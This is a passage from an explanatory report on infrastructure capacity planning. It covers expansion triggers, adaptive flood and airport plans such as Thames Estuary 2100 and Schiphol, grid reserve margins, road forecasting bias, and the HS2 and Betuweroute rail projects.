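| 4% | 5.7 | 0.7 years | 8.2 million |
| 6% | 3.8 | 1.2 years too late | 7.5 million |

The last column gives the trigger for each growth rate. In general, it is

capacity / (1 + g)^(lead time + delay)

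where the delay is the time between traffic reaching a given level and the owner acting on it. The table assumes no delay. If the annual count takes six months to arrive and the board takes another six to approve the work, the trigger at 4% growth falls to 7.9 million. The airport has already passed that level, so a year of paperwork turns a decision that had eight months to spare into one that is four months late.

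A trigger set at a fixed level of traffic suits only one growth rate. If the owner starts building at 8.2 million passengers and growth turns out to be 2%, the expansion opens almost five years early. At 6% growth it opens 1.6 years late, when demand has reached 11 million. Stating the trigger as a time is safer. For example, the owner could start building when the airport could be full within six years at the fastest growth they want to guard against, and recalculate the time remaining every year. The calculation should also cover whatever fills up first, which is often one part of the terminal at the busy hour.

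The owner can gain time by setting an early trigger for design and permits and a later one for construction. If design and permits take two of the five years, an airport that already had both would need only three more years, so even at 6% growth it would have about ten months left before it had to start building. If growth faded, it would have wasted the design fees but not the cost of the building.

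### Mapping a sequence of measures

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways extend this reasoning from one expansion to a long sequence of measures. Planners first work out the threshold at which each measure is no longer enough. They state this threshold as a condition instead of a date, because the condition stays the same when the forecast changes.

A flood wall that can cope with another 40 centimetres of sea level rise will last 100 years if the sea rises by 4 millimetres a year, but only 40 years if it rises by 10. If a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build, the owner must decide to replace the wall by the time the sea has risen 32 centimetres in the slow case, or 20 centimetres in the fast one.

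Planners then draw the possible sequences of measures as a diagram similar to a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its threshold, and links show which other measures could replace it. A pathway is one route across the map. Some routes become unavailable if nobody protects them, for instance when a developer builds houses on land that could have stored floodwater. Planners compare the routes by cost, side effects and the choices each one leaves open, then commit only to the first measures. The stress tests used in Robust Decision Making can help them find the thresholds.

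The plan also specifies what information to monitor. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010) call these items signposts in *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*. When a signpost reaches its trigger value, the response may be a small correction or a reassessment of the whole plan. Planners take other actions before any trigger is reached, to keep a later choice available. At Amsterdam's Schiphol, for example, these included reserving land for another runway and preparing two smaller airports to take charter flights.

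### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, launched a plan of this kind for London and the Thames estuary in 2012. It was the first adaptive flood strategy of its type, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*. The defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes the system as two parts divided by the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates in east London. Upstream, river walls keep out ordinary high tides and the barrier closes against storm tides. Downstream, higher walls have to keep out both.

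Rising seas will eventually make the barrier too low to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Well before then, more high tides will threaten to overtop the upstream walls, so the barrier will have to close more often. The agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and obstruct shipping. Raising the upstream walls reduces the number of closures because the barrier can stay open during higher tides.

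For the Thames Estuary, the Environment Agency fixed the height that the walls must reach at each stage but lets the dates change. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the main changes from the plan's first full review.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choice of option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
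| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Chosen barrier option in operation, and second downstream raising | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream defences | 2100 | 2090 |

The first upstream deadline was brought forward by 15 years. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade of monitoring, had suggested that an earlier date might be necessary because the agency had adopted higher estimates of both future sea level rise and today's spring tides. Downstream, a lower estimate of today's storm tides pointed towards a later date, but the agency kept the 2040 deadline. A better estimate of today's tides can therefore change a deadline even if the forecast sea level rise stays the same.

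The agency moved the choice of barrier earlier for a different reason. The barrier option must still be working by 2070, but the agency now allows 30 years instead of 20 between the choice and that date, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream upgrades from five years to between 10 and 15. To finish by 2040, planning that could once have started in 2035 now has to start between 2025 and 2030, without allowing any time for construction.

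One reason for the slow preparation may be that the agency doesn't own most of the defences. It maintains only 12% of the fixed ones, or 39% by length. More than 3,000 riverbank owners hold flood defences along the Thames, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers. Its members and agency staff discussed whether the upgrades would need new legislation or a separate organisation to deliver them.

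The plan's seven options for the barrier include upgrading the existing one, with or without land to store floodwater, and building a new one further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. Upgrading the barrier and building a new one at Long Reach were the original favourites, but the agency now finds that four options have very similar costs and benefits, so it has kept them all open. Until it chooses, it therefore needs rights to land for every option, including flood storage areas it may never use.

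Whichever option it picks, the agency expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks by 2120, because raising the upstream walls a third time would change the riverside too much. Current sea-level projections don't justify the cost of building the second set now. The agency could add it to a new barrier later, but would have to improve the existing barrier further and then convert it.

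Some areas will not get a next stage. In much of the outer estuary, the agency will maintain the defences at their present height and accept more flooding, because the land is mostly marsh and raising the walls would protect very few properties.

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, barrier closures and the condition of the walls. The Environment Agency reviews these indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. A change that starts just after one review could therefore go unreported for almost five years. The agency also took just over two years to turn the monitoring results of February 2021 into the updated plan of April 2023. Such delays are tolerable for a barrier due in 2070 but would be far too long for the airport in the earlier example.

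The 2023 update changed the plan's dates more than its direction, and the Environment Agency concluded that the estuary was still on the right pathway. In August 2026, the agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its online collection of the plan's documents. It is due to reassess all the barrier options by 2030.

### False alarms and missed signals

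Measurements vary from year to year, so an owner can mistake a short-term fluctuation for a trend or miss a real trend. The Thames Barrier closed about five times a year on average over its first four decades, but 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014. If the trigger for raising the upstream walls had been based on a single year's closures, the owner would have concluded that the work was needed at once.

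Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) reported that 38 of the 43 closures by 18 February that winter were a response to river flooding after exceptional rain, and only five to high tides. It also described a steady increase in closures over the decades. The Environment Agency, with six more years of data, found no statistically significant increase, but expects one as sea level rise accelerates.

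River flows are even harder to interpret. Over 30 years, 93% of the flows the agency analysed increased, but it could not say whether this was a lasting change or natural variation. If the increase lasts, the barrier may have to close more often, and the upstream walls may need raising sooner.

Suppose the airport's long-term growth is either 2% or 6% a year, and actual annual growth is normally distributed around that trend with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The owner averages four years of growth and expands if the average exceeds a trigger. A false alarm (building early) costs £20m, and a missed signal costs £60m in lost traffic and crowding. The last column assumes that the two trends are equally likely.

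| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm if the trend is 2% | Chance of a missed signal if the trend is 6% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 34% | 12% | £6.9m |
| 4% | 21% | 21% | £8.5m |
| 5% | 12% | 34% | £11.5m |

A tighter trigger responds to a smaller change, so it misses fewer real signals but causes more false alarms. Here the tightest of the three triggers is the cheapest because a missed signal costs three times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm cost three times as much as a missed signal, the 5% trigger would be the best of the three.

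A longer record would reduce both errors. With nine years of figures and a trigger of 4%, each error would have a 12% probability. But at 6% growth, the airport would have been full for about five years by then. The parking garage's two-year rule also filters out a single odd year, but adds a further delay.

Choosing a less variable signpost often helps more. The Environment Agency uses projections of the average height of spring tides, instead of the trend in closures, to predict when closures will reach the limit of 50 a year. An airport might similarly watch airlines' aircraft orders or requests for landing slots, which can change before passenger numbers do.

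Better forecasts can also reduce false alarms without causing more missed signals. The agency sometimes closes the barrier as a precaution when it is unsure how high a tide will be, and these closures count towards the limit. Its plan assumes that by 2040 it will forecast every high tide to within 20 centimetres, as it already does for almost all of them. If it cannot reduce precautionary closures, it may have to raise the upstream walls earlier, so spending money on forecasting could postpone some construction.

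### When waiting teaches too little

In the earlier example, waiting a year gained the owner of the £100m plant about £14m because demand was certain by then, but real evidence is seldom that clear.

Suppose instead that growth is equally likely to be 6%, which makes the plant worth £150m, or 2%, which makes it worth £70m. The owner can only observe growth that is as variable as the airport's. After one year, the best rule is to build unless measured growth is below about 0.8%, and waiting gains only £1.8m. The gain peaks at £4.1m after about five years, then falls because each further year adds less information while delaying the profit.

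Those figures leave out what the plant would have earned during the wait. When a year of waiting settled the question, it was worthwhile unless a year of operation under high demand was worth more than about £28m. When the year produced only noisy data, that limit fell to about £3.5m. An owner who expects a busy plant to earn more than that in a year is usually better off building now, or building a small first stage, than collecting another year of data.

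Sometimes waiting produces almost no relevant evidence. The owner of a new railway cannot observe how passengers will use it until some of it is open, so another year of road traffic counts may not improve the forecast much. The owner would learn more by opening a short first section, provided that it was useful on its own.

Evidence about sea level also accumulates slowly. At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The Environment Agency plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest scenario in the UK's 2018 projections. Reaching that level would require an average rise of nearly 13 millimetres a year from 2018 onwards. The rise so far is consistent with that scenario, but much of the acceleration would come after the agency has to choose a barrier. The agency can postpone construction if the sea rises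 more slowly, but it cannot wait for certainty and still have a new barrier working by 2070.

### A test at Schiphol

Kwakkel and colleagues used a computer model to compare an adaptive plan for Schiphol with a fixed master plan over 30 years. The fixed plan opened a new runway in 2020 and moved up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports, regardless of demand. The adaptive plan prepared for both measures but started building only when a trigger was met.

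The plan's main trigger for the runway was 450,000 take-offs and landings a year. The runway would open five years after traffic reached that level. If traffic approached 510,000, some flights would move to the other airports. The plan would also limit flights if the area affected by noise grew by 20%, tighten those limits if it grew by 50%, and bring the runway forward if crosswinds became more frequent.

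The researchers ran each plan 2,000 times, 50 times under each of 40 combinations of assumptions about population, weather and technology. In each run, demand changed at random every year, based on growth at the world's 30 largest airports between 2000 and 2008. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Result | Fixed plan | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Area within the noise limit line after 30 years (km²) | 2.4 to 44.2 | 6.7 to 37.8 |
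| Use of practical annual capacity after 30 years | 6% to 120% | 30% to 130% |
| Index of accident risk to people nearby, total | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Flights demanded but not served, total | 0 to 540,449 | 0 to 948,461 |

Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that the adaptive plan reduces the risk of bad results while keeping most of the chance of good ones. It avoided unnecessary runway building when demand was low, and its worst results for noise and accident risk were better than the fixed plan's. But in its worst run it left 75% more flights unserved than the fixed plan did, because the noise triggers restricted traffic. About 99% of its runs were close to the best possible result on this measure, though an airline might still object that the plan met its noise target by turning away flights.

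Like any fixed level, the runway trigger also does not account for how fast traffic is growing. At 2.5% growth a year, traffic takes five years to go from 450,000 movements to 510,000, so the runway would open just in time. At 5% growth, traffic would reach 510,000 about two and a half years before the runway opened.

The test was not entirely fair to either plan. The fixed plan could not change in 30 years, though a real airport would probably revise it. The adaptive plan included triggers for reassessing everything, but the model only recorded when they were met and continued as before. The results also left out noise at the two smaller airports, which made the fixed plan look better because it always sent flights there. The model assumed that managers would act on every trigger, although politicians sometimes override them.

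The comparison left out construction costs and revenue, so it cannot show whether the adaptive plan was worth its cost. In *Dynamic adaptive policies*, Yzer, Walker and colleagues (2014) later compared costs and benefits at Schiphol and found that an adaptive plan did better than a fixed one. They call this a first indication that such plans might improve the performance of very large projects.

Kwakkel and colleagues liken simulations of this kind to animal experiments in medicine. They put a question mark for the infrastructure equivalent of clinical trials, because nobody can run two plans side by side at the same airport for 30 years.

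## What does a finding of spare capacity show?

A facility can be nearly full by one measure and half empty by another, so an owner who monitors demand and finds spare capacity may not have a good reason to postpone the next stage.

Suppose a railway provides the same number of seats in each of four hours. Its trains are 95% full in the busiest hour and 40% full in the other three, or 54% full on average. If demand grows by 2% a year in every hour, the average suggests that the trains have room for another 31 years of growth, but the busiest ones will be full in less than three years. Only the busy-hour figure helps the owner decide when to order more carriages, though the average is more useful to someone considering cheaper off-peak tickets.

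### Seats, paths and bottlenecks

A line can have no room for another train even when half the seats on its trains are empty. Every train needs a path, a slot in the timetable on each stretch of track it uses, and a train with ten passengers takes up as much track as one with 500.

In July 2025 the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, rejected three companies' applications to run new trains on the West Coast Main Line from London. Tobyn (2025), in *Applications for access to the West Coast Main Line (WCML)*, set out the regulator's reasons. Between London and Rugby, nine paths a day in each direction were free in theory. Network Rail, which runs the track, leaves them empty as "firebreaks", gaps that help the timetable recover when trains run late. On a bad day, delays use up almost all of this time. Each application would have filled all or nearly all of the gaps, so the regulator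 expected more delays for everyone else.

The proposed trains were bound for places as far apart as Rochdale, Birmingham and Wrexham, but all of them had to get from London to Rugby first, so free track further north would not have helped. Another bottleneck, Handsacre Junction, north of Birmingham, has room for eight passenger and four freight trains an hour. High Speed 2, a new railway under construction from London, will send trains onto the existing line there. Unless that line is expanded, each new train will displace an existing one.

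The regulator's efforts to protect a firebreak also led it to bar passengers from the 7am train from Manchester to London. Railnews (2026) reports that from mid-December 2025 the train was to run empty with a full crew, so that Network Rail could change or cancel it without inconveniencing anyone. The regulator reversed the decision after protests. In a statement to a parliamentary committee, ORR (2026) said that Network Rail and the train company had not made it clear enough that the train would run anyway, because the company needed it in London for the 9.30 to Glasgow. On an ordinary day, the ban would therefore have left hundreds of seats empty without freeing any track.

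### Power stations that cannot deliver

In electricity, the gap between existing and available capacity can be very large. Certrec's *NPCC Reliability Assessment Projects Sufficient Electricity Supply to Meet Winter Demand* reports expected generating capacity of 161,426 megawatts and expected peak demand of 112,810 for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada in the winter of 2025–26, a difference of almost 49,000. After allowing for transmission limits and required reserves, operators had between 15,511 and 25,177 megawatts of usable spare capacity over the winter.

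Power stations also break down. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports that the energy American plants were unavailable to supply rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 for gas, citing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Even gas plants in working order depend on fuel supply. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, reports that NERC considers the grid better prepared for this winter than last, but that limits on pipelines and power lines could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England in extreme weather.

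### How safe is a forecast margin?

Suppose planners forecast demand of 90 for a facility that can serve 100. Whether the spare 10 is enough depends on how wrong the forecast might be. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a shortage is

1 − Φ((capacity − forecast) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

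| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of shortage with capacity of 100 | Capacity needed to cut the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 98 |
| 10 | 16% | 106 |
| 17 | 28% | 118 |
| 25 | 34% | 131 |

A standard deviation of 17 implies an average error of about 15% of the forecast, which is not pessimistic, since the average error in the largest archive of road forecasts is slightly higher, at 17%. When a shortage occurs in that case, demand exceeds capacity by about 10 on average, which is roughly the amount of spare capacity the planners had expected.

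Forecast errors usually grow over longer periods, so a margin of 10 might be ample for next year but thin for 15 years ahead. The acceptable chance of a shortage depends on how much harm it would do.

### Spare capacity kept on purpose

Grid planners keep spare capacity deliberately, because supply has to match demand at every moment. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) defines the reserve margin as

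(capacity expected at the peak − forecast peak demand) / forecast peak demand

after deducting the demand of customers who have agreed to use less when asked. The forecast is a midpoint, so there is an even chance that demand will be higher. A grid with no margin would therefore have a 50% chance of running short at the peak even if every power station worked as expected. In the most extreme winter weather, demand can exceed the forecast by as much as 25%, according to a NERC warning that the American Public Power Association quotes.

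Most regions set their target margin so that they expect a shortage on only one day in ten years. This requires a margin of 13.75% in Texas, while MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, needs 8.1% in summer and 26.2% in spring. One likely reason for the high spring figure is that many power stations close for maintenance then.

Only capacity above the target is surplus. Canada's Maritime provinces had an expected margin of 16.9% for the winter of 2025–26, which Power Magazine reports as a shortfall because the provinces' target is 20%. ReliabilityFirst's *Summer Reliability Assessment* gives a forecast margin of 26.2% for PJM, the largest grid operator in North America, for the summer of 2026, and a requirement of 18.6%. The difference, 7.6% of peak demand, is the starting point for estimating how much capacity PJM could do without.

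A shortage is still possible when the margin is far above the target. Texas expected a margin of 36% in the winter of 2025–26, yet S&P Global reports that the state's grid operator estimated a 1.8% chance of having to cut customers off on the forecast peak day in January. The one-day-in-ten-years standard allows an average of 0.1 days of shortage a year, so that day alone would account for almost a fifth of the annual allowance.

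A reserve margin describes only the hour of highest demand, but a grid that relies on solar power may have the least electricity to spare after sunset. NERC now considers the reserve margin an insufficient measure for most regions, because wind and solar output varies and fuel supplies can fail. It wants planners to simulate every hour of the year and estimate how much demand would go unmet.

Analysts also disagree about which resources to count. Both NERC and the US energy regulator FERC (2026) found enough capacity everywhere for a normal summer, but NERC judged New England and the Northwest to be at elevated risk in extreme conditions. Brooks (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*, also counted power stations that were likely to connect, imports without firm contracts and operators' emergency measures. With these included, every region had at least 5% more reserves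 than its target. The imports are probably the least dependable of the additions, because a heatwave that strains one region may also leave its neighbours with no power to sell.

### If nobody builds the road

Promoters of a new road often argue that the existing one will soon be full. Their evidence is a "do-nothing" forecast, which predicts traffic without the new road. Researchers can seldom check such a forecast, because the new road usually opens and changes the traffic.

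Nicolaisen and Næss (2013), in *The (in)accuracy of travel demand forecasts*, identified 35 road projects, 15 in Denmark and 20 in the UK, that had not opened by the forecast year. Traffic on the existing roads averaged 7% below the do-nothing forecast, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 11.2%. Individual results ranged from 34% below the forecast to 21% above it. The standard deviation was about 12 percentage points, roughly a third of that for forecasts of traffic on completed roads, so bias accounts for a larger share of the total error than it does for completed roads.

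They could not establish the cause, but most of the forecasts assumed that traffic would grow at a fixed rate every year. In reality, some drivers facing a longer queue travel at another time, go somewhere else or stay at home.

An error of 7% can greatly change the predicted delay on a busy road, because delays rise steeply as a road fills up. Nicolaisen and Næss consider a road that can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour in each lane. At 1,900 vehicles an hour, traffic moves 21% more slowly than on an empty road, and at 1,995 it moves 43% more slowly. A journey that takes ten minutes on the empty road would take 12.7 minutes at the lower volume and 17.5 at the higher. Overestimating traffic by 5% would therefore almost triple both the predicted delay and the time that a new road appears to save each driver. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the same percentage error would make almost no difference.

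*Roads to nowhere* (Nicolaisen and Næss, 2015), the published version of the study, concludes that appraisals overstate the benefits of road building as a way of relieving congestion. Næss and colleagues describe earlier case studies that found a similar "pessimism bias" against not building. So a claim that a road will be full by 2035 deserves some scepticism. If traffic grows by 2% a year, a 7% overestimate brings the predicted date forward by three to four years.

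The sample is small, though, and may not be typical. Authorities may have delayed some of these roads because traffic was growing slowly, in which case do-nothing forecasts for other roads could be more accurate. Lower traffic also doesn't prove that the new road was unnecessary. Drivers who gave up a trip because of congestion don't appear in a traffic count, but they would have benefited from a faster road.

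### Roads that fill up because they are there

Some of those drivers return when a new road opens, and their trips are part of its induced traffic. Other people drive to more distant shops or switch from the train, and over time some may move further from work.

Suppose a road has two lanes in each direction and carries 3,800 vehicles an hour one way, 95% of its capacity in that direction. A third lane each way would reduce that to 63% if traffic stayed the same. If traffic then grew 2% a year, the road would take about 20 years to become as full as before. But if the faster journey immediately attracted 25% more traffic, the road would start at 79% of capacity and return to 95% in about nine years. The spare capacity would run out sooner than forecast because the new lane had attracted more traffic.

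Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012) show in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand* that leaving induced traffic out of a forecast can seriously bias an appraisal, especially where many people would drive more if the roads were clearer. A small underestimate of traffic can lead to a large overestimate of the time saved, because the extra vehicles bring back some of the congestion. If the do-nothing forecast is also too high, both errors make the new road look better than it is.

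Prices seem to matter too. Welde and Odeck (2011), in *Do Planners Get it Right?*, found that Norwegian traffic forecasts were fairly accurate for toll roads but generally too low for free ones. They suggest that planners may have ignored induced traffic. A toll would discourage many of these additional trips, which could explain the difference.

Induced traffic has some value, since people who make an extra trip presumably gain something from it. Widening a half-empty road induces little traffic because it saves drivers almost no time. A road that fills up soon after opening may have met a real need, but its traffic alone is not enough to show that the forecast of need was right.

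### Is there time to wait?

Spare capacity is a good reason to delay the next stage if it exists where it is needed during the busy hour and will last longer than that stage takes to build. An owner who follows Manne's formula will have years of spare capacity much of the time, so spare capacity alone doesn't show that anyone built too much.

A comfortable margin can disappear quickly. The Spokesman-Review reported in January 2026 that PJM's reserve margin was likely to fall from nearly 30% to about 14% by 2030. NERC expects it to drop below the target in 2029, because demand is rising, power stations are closing and new ones are not opening fast enough. A power station that takes five years to build would open too late to prevent that, even if construction had started at the beginning of 2026.

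The owner should also find out whether cheaper measures could release more capacity. A new West Coast Main Line timetable in December 2022 created an extra hourly path in each direction between London and Liverpool, but Network Rail's simulations predicted that punctuality would get worse once trains began to use the extra paths.

On the railway whose busiest trains are 95% full, 2% annual growth would fill them in 2.6 years. If cheaper off-peak tickets led a tenth of the peak passengers to travel in the other three hours, the peak trains would have room for almost eight years of growth. If the owner also lengthened some platforms so that ten-carriage trains could replace eight-carriage ones, there would be room for about 19 years of growth. The owner could then postpone even a new line that takes 15 years to plan and build. But at 4% growth, the same measures would last less than ten years,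 and the new line would open more than five years after the trains had filled, even if planning started today.

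## What do decision-makers do when told there is spare capacity?

An owner who learns that a facility has spare capacity can defer the next stage or shrink it. But owners also dispute the measurement, give another reason for building, carry on because they have already committed too much, or look for ways to use the surplus. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of large, controversial projects. Routine deferrals, such as a water company postponing a pumping station, rarely become case studies, so the published record probably makes decision-makers look more stubborn than they are.

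### Half-empty trains from Euston

The British government planned High Speed 2 (HS2) as a Y-shaped railway. The first phase, from London to Birmingham, was to open in 2026, and branches to Manchester and Leeds were to follow by 2033. One of the main arguments for building it was that the West Coast Main Line would soon be full. Professor Andrew McNaughton told Parliament that planners had expected this to happen by around the mid-2020s.

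Opponents responded by counting passengers. According to the Birmingham Post, researchers counted people boarding long-distance trains at London Euston between 4.30pm and 7pm on three weekdays, and found the trains 56% full on average. The campaign group Stop HS2 reported that trains to Manchester were only 45% full, although those making an extra stop at Milton Keynes had more passengers than seats.

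Official figures were similar. In 2011 passengers filled 52.5% of the seats on Virgin's long-distance trains leaving Euston between 4pm and 7pm, slightly less than in 2008, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *HS2 opponents jump on Virgin peak passenger figures* (2012). Martin Tett, whose council was one of 18 challenging HS2 in court, said the numbers "blow apart the last prop" of the government's argument.

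In 2015 the House of Lords economic affairs committee found that long-distance trains at Euston were 43% full on average and 50% to 60% full at peak times. The Construction Index's *Lords slam HS2 as too expensive and not needed* reports that the government had not published full data on railway use, citing commercial sensitivity. Outsiders therefore could not check how much more crowded than average some trains were.

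### What the averages left out

In a 2014 letter in TransportXtra, *Correcting the misleading claims of HS2's critics*, a council transport planner objected to the popular figure of 170 passengers per train. The figure was total passenger-miles divided by total train-miles, so it did not describe any actual train.

The results also depended on which hours were counted. Cheaper fares began at 7pm, just after both evening counts ended. Three-quarters of the trains leaving London in the next hour were more than 80% full in standard class, according to the government's formal reply to the Lords, the Department for Transport's *House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee* (2015). A later official average of 67%, for autumn 2014, includes that hour and counts only standard-class seats, so comparing it with the 52.5% for 2011 would exaggerate how quickly the trains were filling.

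The government's stronger argument was that the line was short of track. At the busiest times it already carried 15 or 16 fast trains an hour. Commuter trains shared the tracks, and those leaving Euston in the last hour of the evening peak had 120 passengers for every 100 seats. HS2's first phase would move most long-distance trains onto new track, raising the total number of fast trains at Euston to 23 an hour. A train to Manchester could therefore have empty seats while the line had too little track for commuters from Northampton.

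The Department for Transport's *Supplement to the October 2013 Strategic Case for HS2* (2015) forecast how full peak trains would be in 2033/34. The table gives evening figures for long-distance trains and morning figures for commuter trains, whose capacity includes some standing room. In autumn 2014, these long-distance trains were on average 67% full and the commuter trains 84% full.

| Option | Long-distance, 2% annual growth | Long-distance, 3.7% | Commuter, 1.8% | Commuter, 3% |
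|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing timetable | 99% | 135% | 117% | 142% |
| Longer trains | 74% | 102% | 91% | 111% |
| Longer trains and £2.5bn of track upgrades | 67% | 91% | 87% | 106% |
| First phase of HS2 | 56% | 76% | 55% | 67% |

At the lower growth rates, which the economic case for HS2 used, the upgrade would have left long-distance trains as full in 2033/34 as in 2014, and commuter trains only slightly fuller. A shortage of seats alone therefore could not justify a new railway unless demand grew faster. The government had some reason to expect faster growth, because long-distance passenger numbers on the line had grown by about 5% a year since the mid-1990s. It also argued that the upgrade would do little for freight, and that upgrading existing lines instead of building the whole of HS2 would require the equivalent of 14 years of weekend closures.

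Demand then grew much more slowly than either forecast. The pandemic cut rail journeys in Great Britain from about 1.74 billion in the year to March 2020 to 388 million the year after. By the year to March 2025 they had recovered to 1.73 billion, about 5% more than ten years earlier. Growth of 2% a year would have added 22%. Commuting and business trips recovered less than leisure trips. The trend on trains from Euston may differ from these national totals.

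Paths remained scarce. A 2013 study had identified three possible extra paths an hour in each direction, but by May 2020 none of them could support a regular service throughout the day, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *West Coast Main Line Capacity Assessment 2020*. In 2025 the regulator turned down three more companies, as Tobyn explained to them. The loadings were a fair reason to suspect that demand for long-distance seats might not justify HS2, but the critics were wrong to treat them as evidence of whether the track had room for more trains.

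A Network Rail study reported in Readly (2023) found that, even with HS2 complete to Manchester, requests for the capacity it released would exceed what the old line could provide. These requests need careful reading because they included towns' expansion plans, and a town can ask for an hourly train to London without knowing how many people would use it.

### Other reasons for the same railway

The government told the Lords that extra capacity was only part of the reason for HS2. It also expected faster journeys to help the economy of northern England and the Midlands. The trip between Birmingham and Manchester, for example, would take 40 minutes instead of about an hour and a half.

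This was not necessarily a change of purpose, because the government had already named rebalancing the economy as one of its two main objectives. Large projects tend to have several aims from the start, so the evidence that officials invent new ones to escape an awkward finding is usually weak, as it is here. But emphasising a different aim changes what critics have to disprove, and should also change which alternatives the government compares.

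If the aim was to help the north, for instance, improving railways between northern cities might have done more. The Lords committee suggested considering those links, or building the northern parts of HS2 first. The government answered that it did not have to choose, because it was investing in both. Hansard's *Economic Case for HS2 (Economic Affairs Committee Report)* (2015) records the transport secretary saying in June 2015 that "the time to debate the various merits of high-speed rail is over". Four years later the committee complained in UK Parliament's *HS2 needs a major rethink, says Lords report* that it still had no satisfactory answers.

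### Cancelling the later phases

Governments eventually cut most of the later phases anyway. In November 2021 they dropped most of the branch to Leeds, and in October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, cancelled the rest of the line north of the Birmingham area. Sunak blamed rising costs, delays and the change in business travel since the pandemic. So lower demand contributed to the decision, but we can't tell how much, because the cost had risen so far that the government might have cancelled the line even if its trains had been full.

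Shrinking HS2 saved money but removed much of the extra capacity. Industrial News' *250,000 seats a day on the WCML?* points out that the existing line will gain no capacity north of Lichfield. Without a new station in Manchester, HS2 trains to the city will have to be 200 metres long instead of the planned 400, making them shorter than the 265-metre trains they replace.

HS2 had phases, but the design of the first relied on the later ones. After the government cancelled the later phases, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the first phase alone would cost significantly more than its benefits were worth. The option to stop after the first stage is worth little to an owner if that stage's benefits don't cover its costs.

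HS2 is still under construction in late 2026, and in November HS2 (2026) announced that a tunnel had reached Old Oak Common, its new station in west London. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) gives a projected construction cost of up to £102.7 billion, with completion expected between 2040 and 2043. The government plans to run the trains more slowly to save money. The National Audit Office doubts that this will save as much as ministers think (Civil Service World, *DfT still faces 'high level of uncertainty' over HS2 costs, watchdog warns*, 2026).

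Instead of the cancelled phases, the government is planning Northern Powerhouse Rail, a set of faster links between northern cities with a £45 billion budget. The High Speed Rail Group (2026), an industry body, welcomed the government's renewed commitment to the scheme in the October Budget. MPs are less confident, and Young (2026), in *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn*, reports their complaint that it has no detailed design after 12 years.

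The government also wants to restore a link between Birmingham and Manchester, and *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) describes the effort. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, objected strongly when Sunak cancelled the link. The Department for Transport has not yet set out how it will dispose of the land it no longer needs for HS2. The Public Accounts Committee may press the department on the delay, but any land it still owns along the route would now be useful.

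### A Dutch freight line that could have stopped early

The Betuweroute, a 160-kilometre freight railway from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany, is a clearer case of a project going ahead despite a finding of spare capacity. In 1995 the CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, concluded that the existing east–west lines could carry more freight than expected and that the government could therefore build the new line in stages.

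Pelle (1995) argued for building in stages. A first section linking the harbour to the national network would raise rail capacity on the east–west route from 12 million tonnes to between 20 and 22 million. The government could build the rest once it was surer that demand would keep growing. If growth stalled, perhaps because European countries would not agree to tax lorries more heavily, it could spend the money on something else. More money was also at stake than before, because the official cost estimate was about 40% higher than two years earlier, according to the CPB's *Economic effects of the Betuweroute based on recent information* (1995).

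The government decided to build the whole line. The railway opened in stages, the harbour section in 2004 and the rest in 2007, but the later section did not depend on demand. One of the conditions for stopping had arguably been met by then. A later paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, found that the freight forecasts were largely no longer valid, partly because some assumed heavy charges on lorries that the government did not plan to introduce.

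In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) give this case as an example of lock-in, meaning over-commitment to an inefficient project or design. They looked for four signs: money or time already spent, a need to justify earlier choices, growing commitment despite bad news, and a refusal to consider alternatives. They found all four in the Betuweroute and in HSL-South, the Dutch high-speed line from Amsterdam towards Belgium.

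In both cases, they argue, the point of no return came in 1992, when the government began a special planning procedure, four years before the formal decision to build. The cost overruns are much larger when measured from 1992. The Betuweroute cost 12.7% more than the 1996 estimate but 64.6% more than the 1992 estimate. For HSL-South, the overruns are 110% and 404% respectively.

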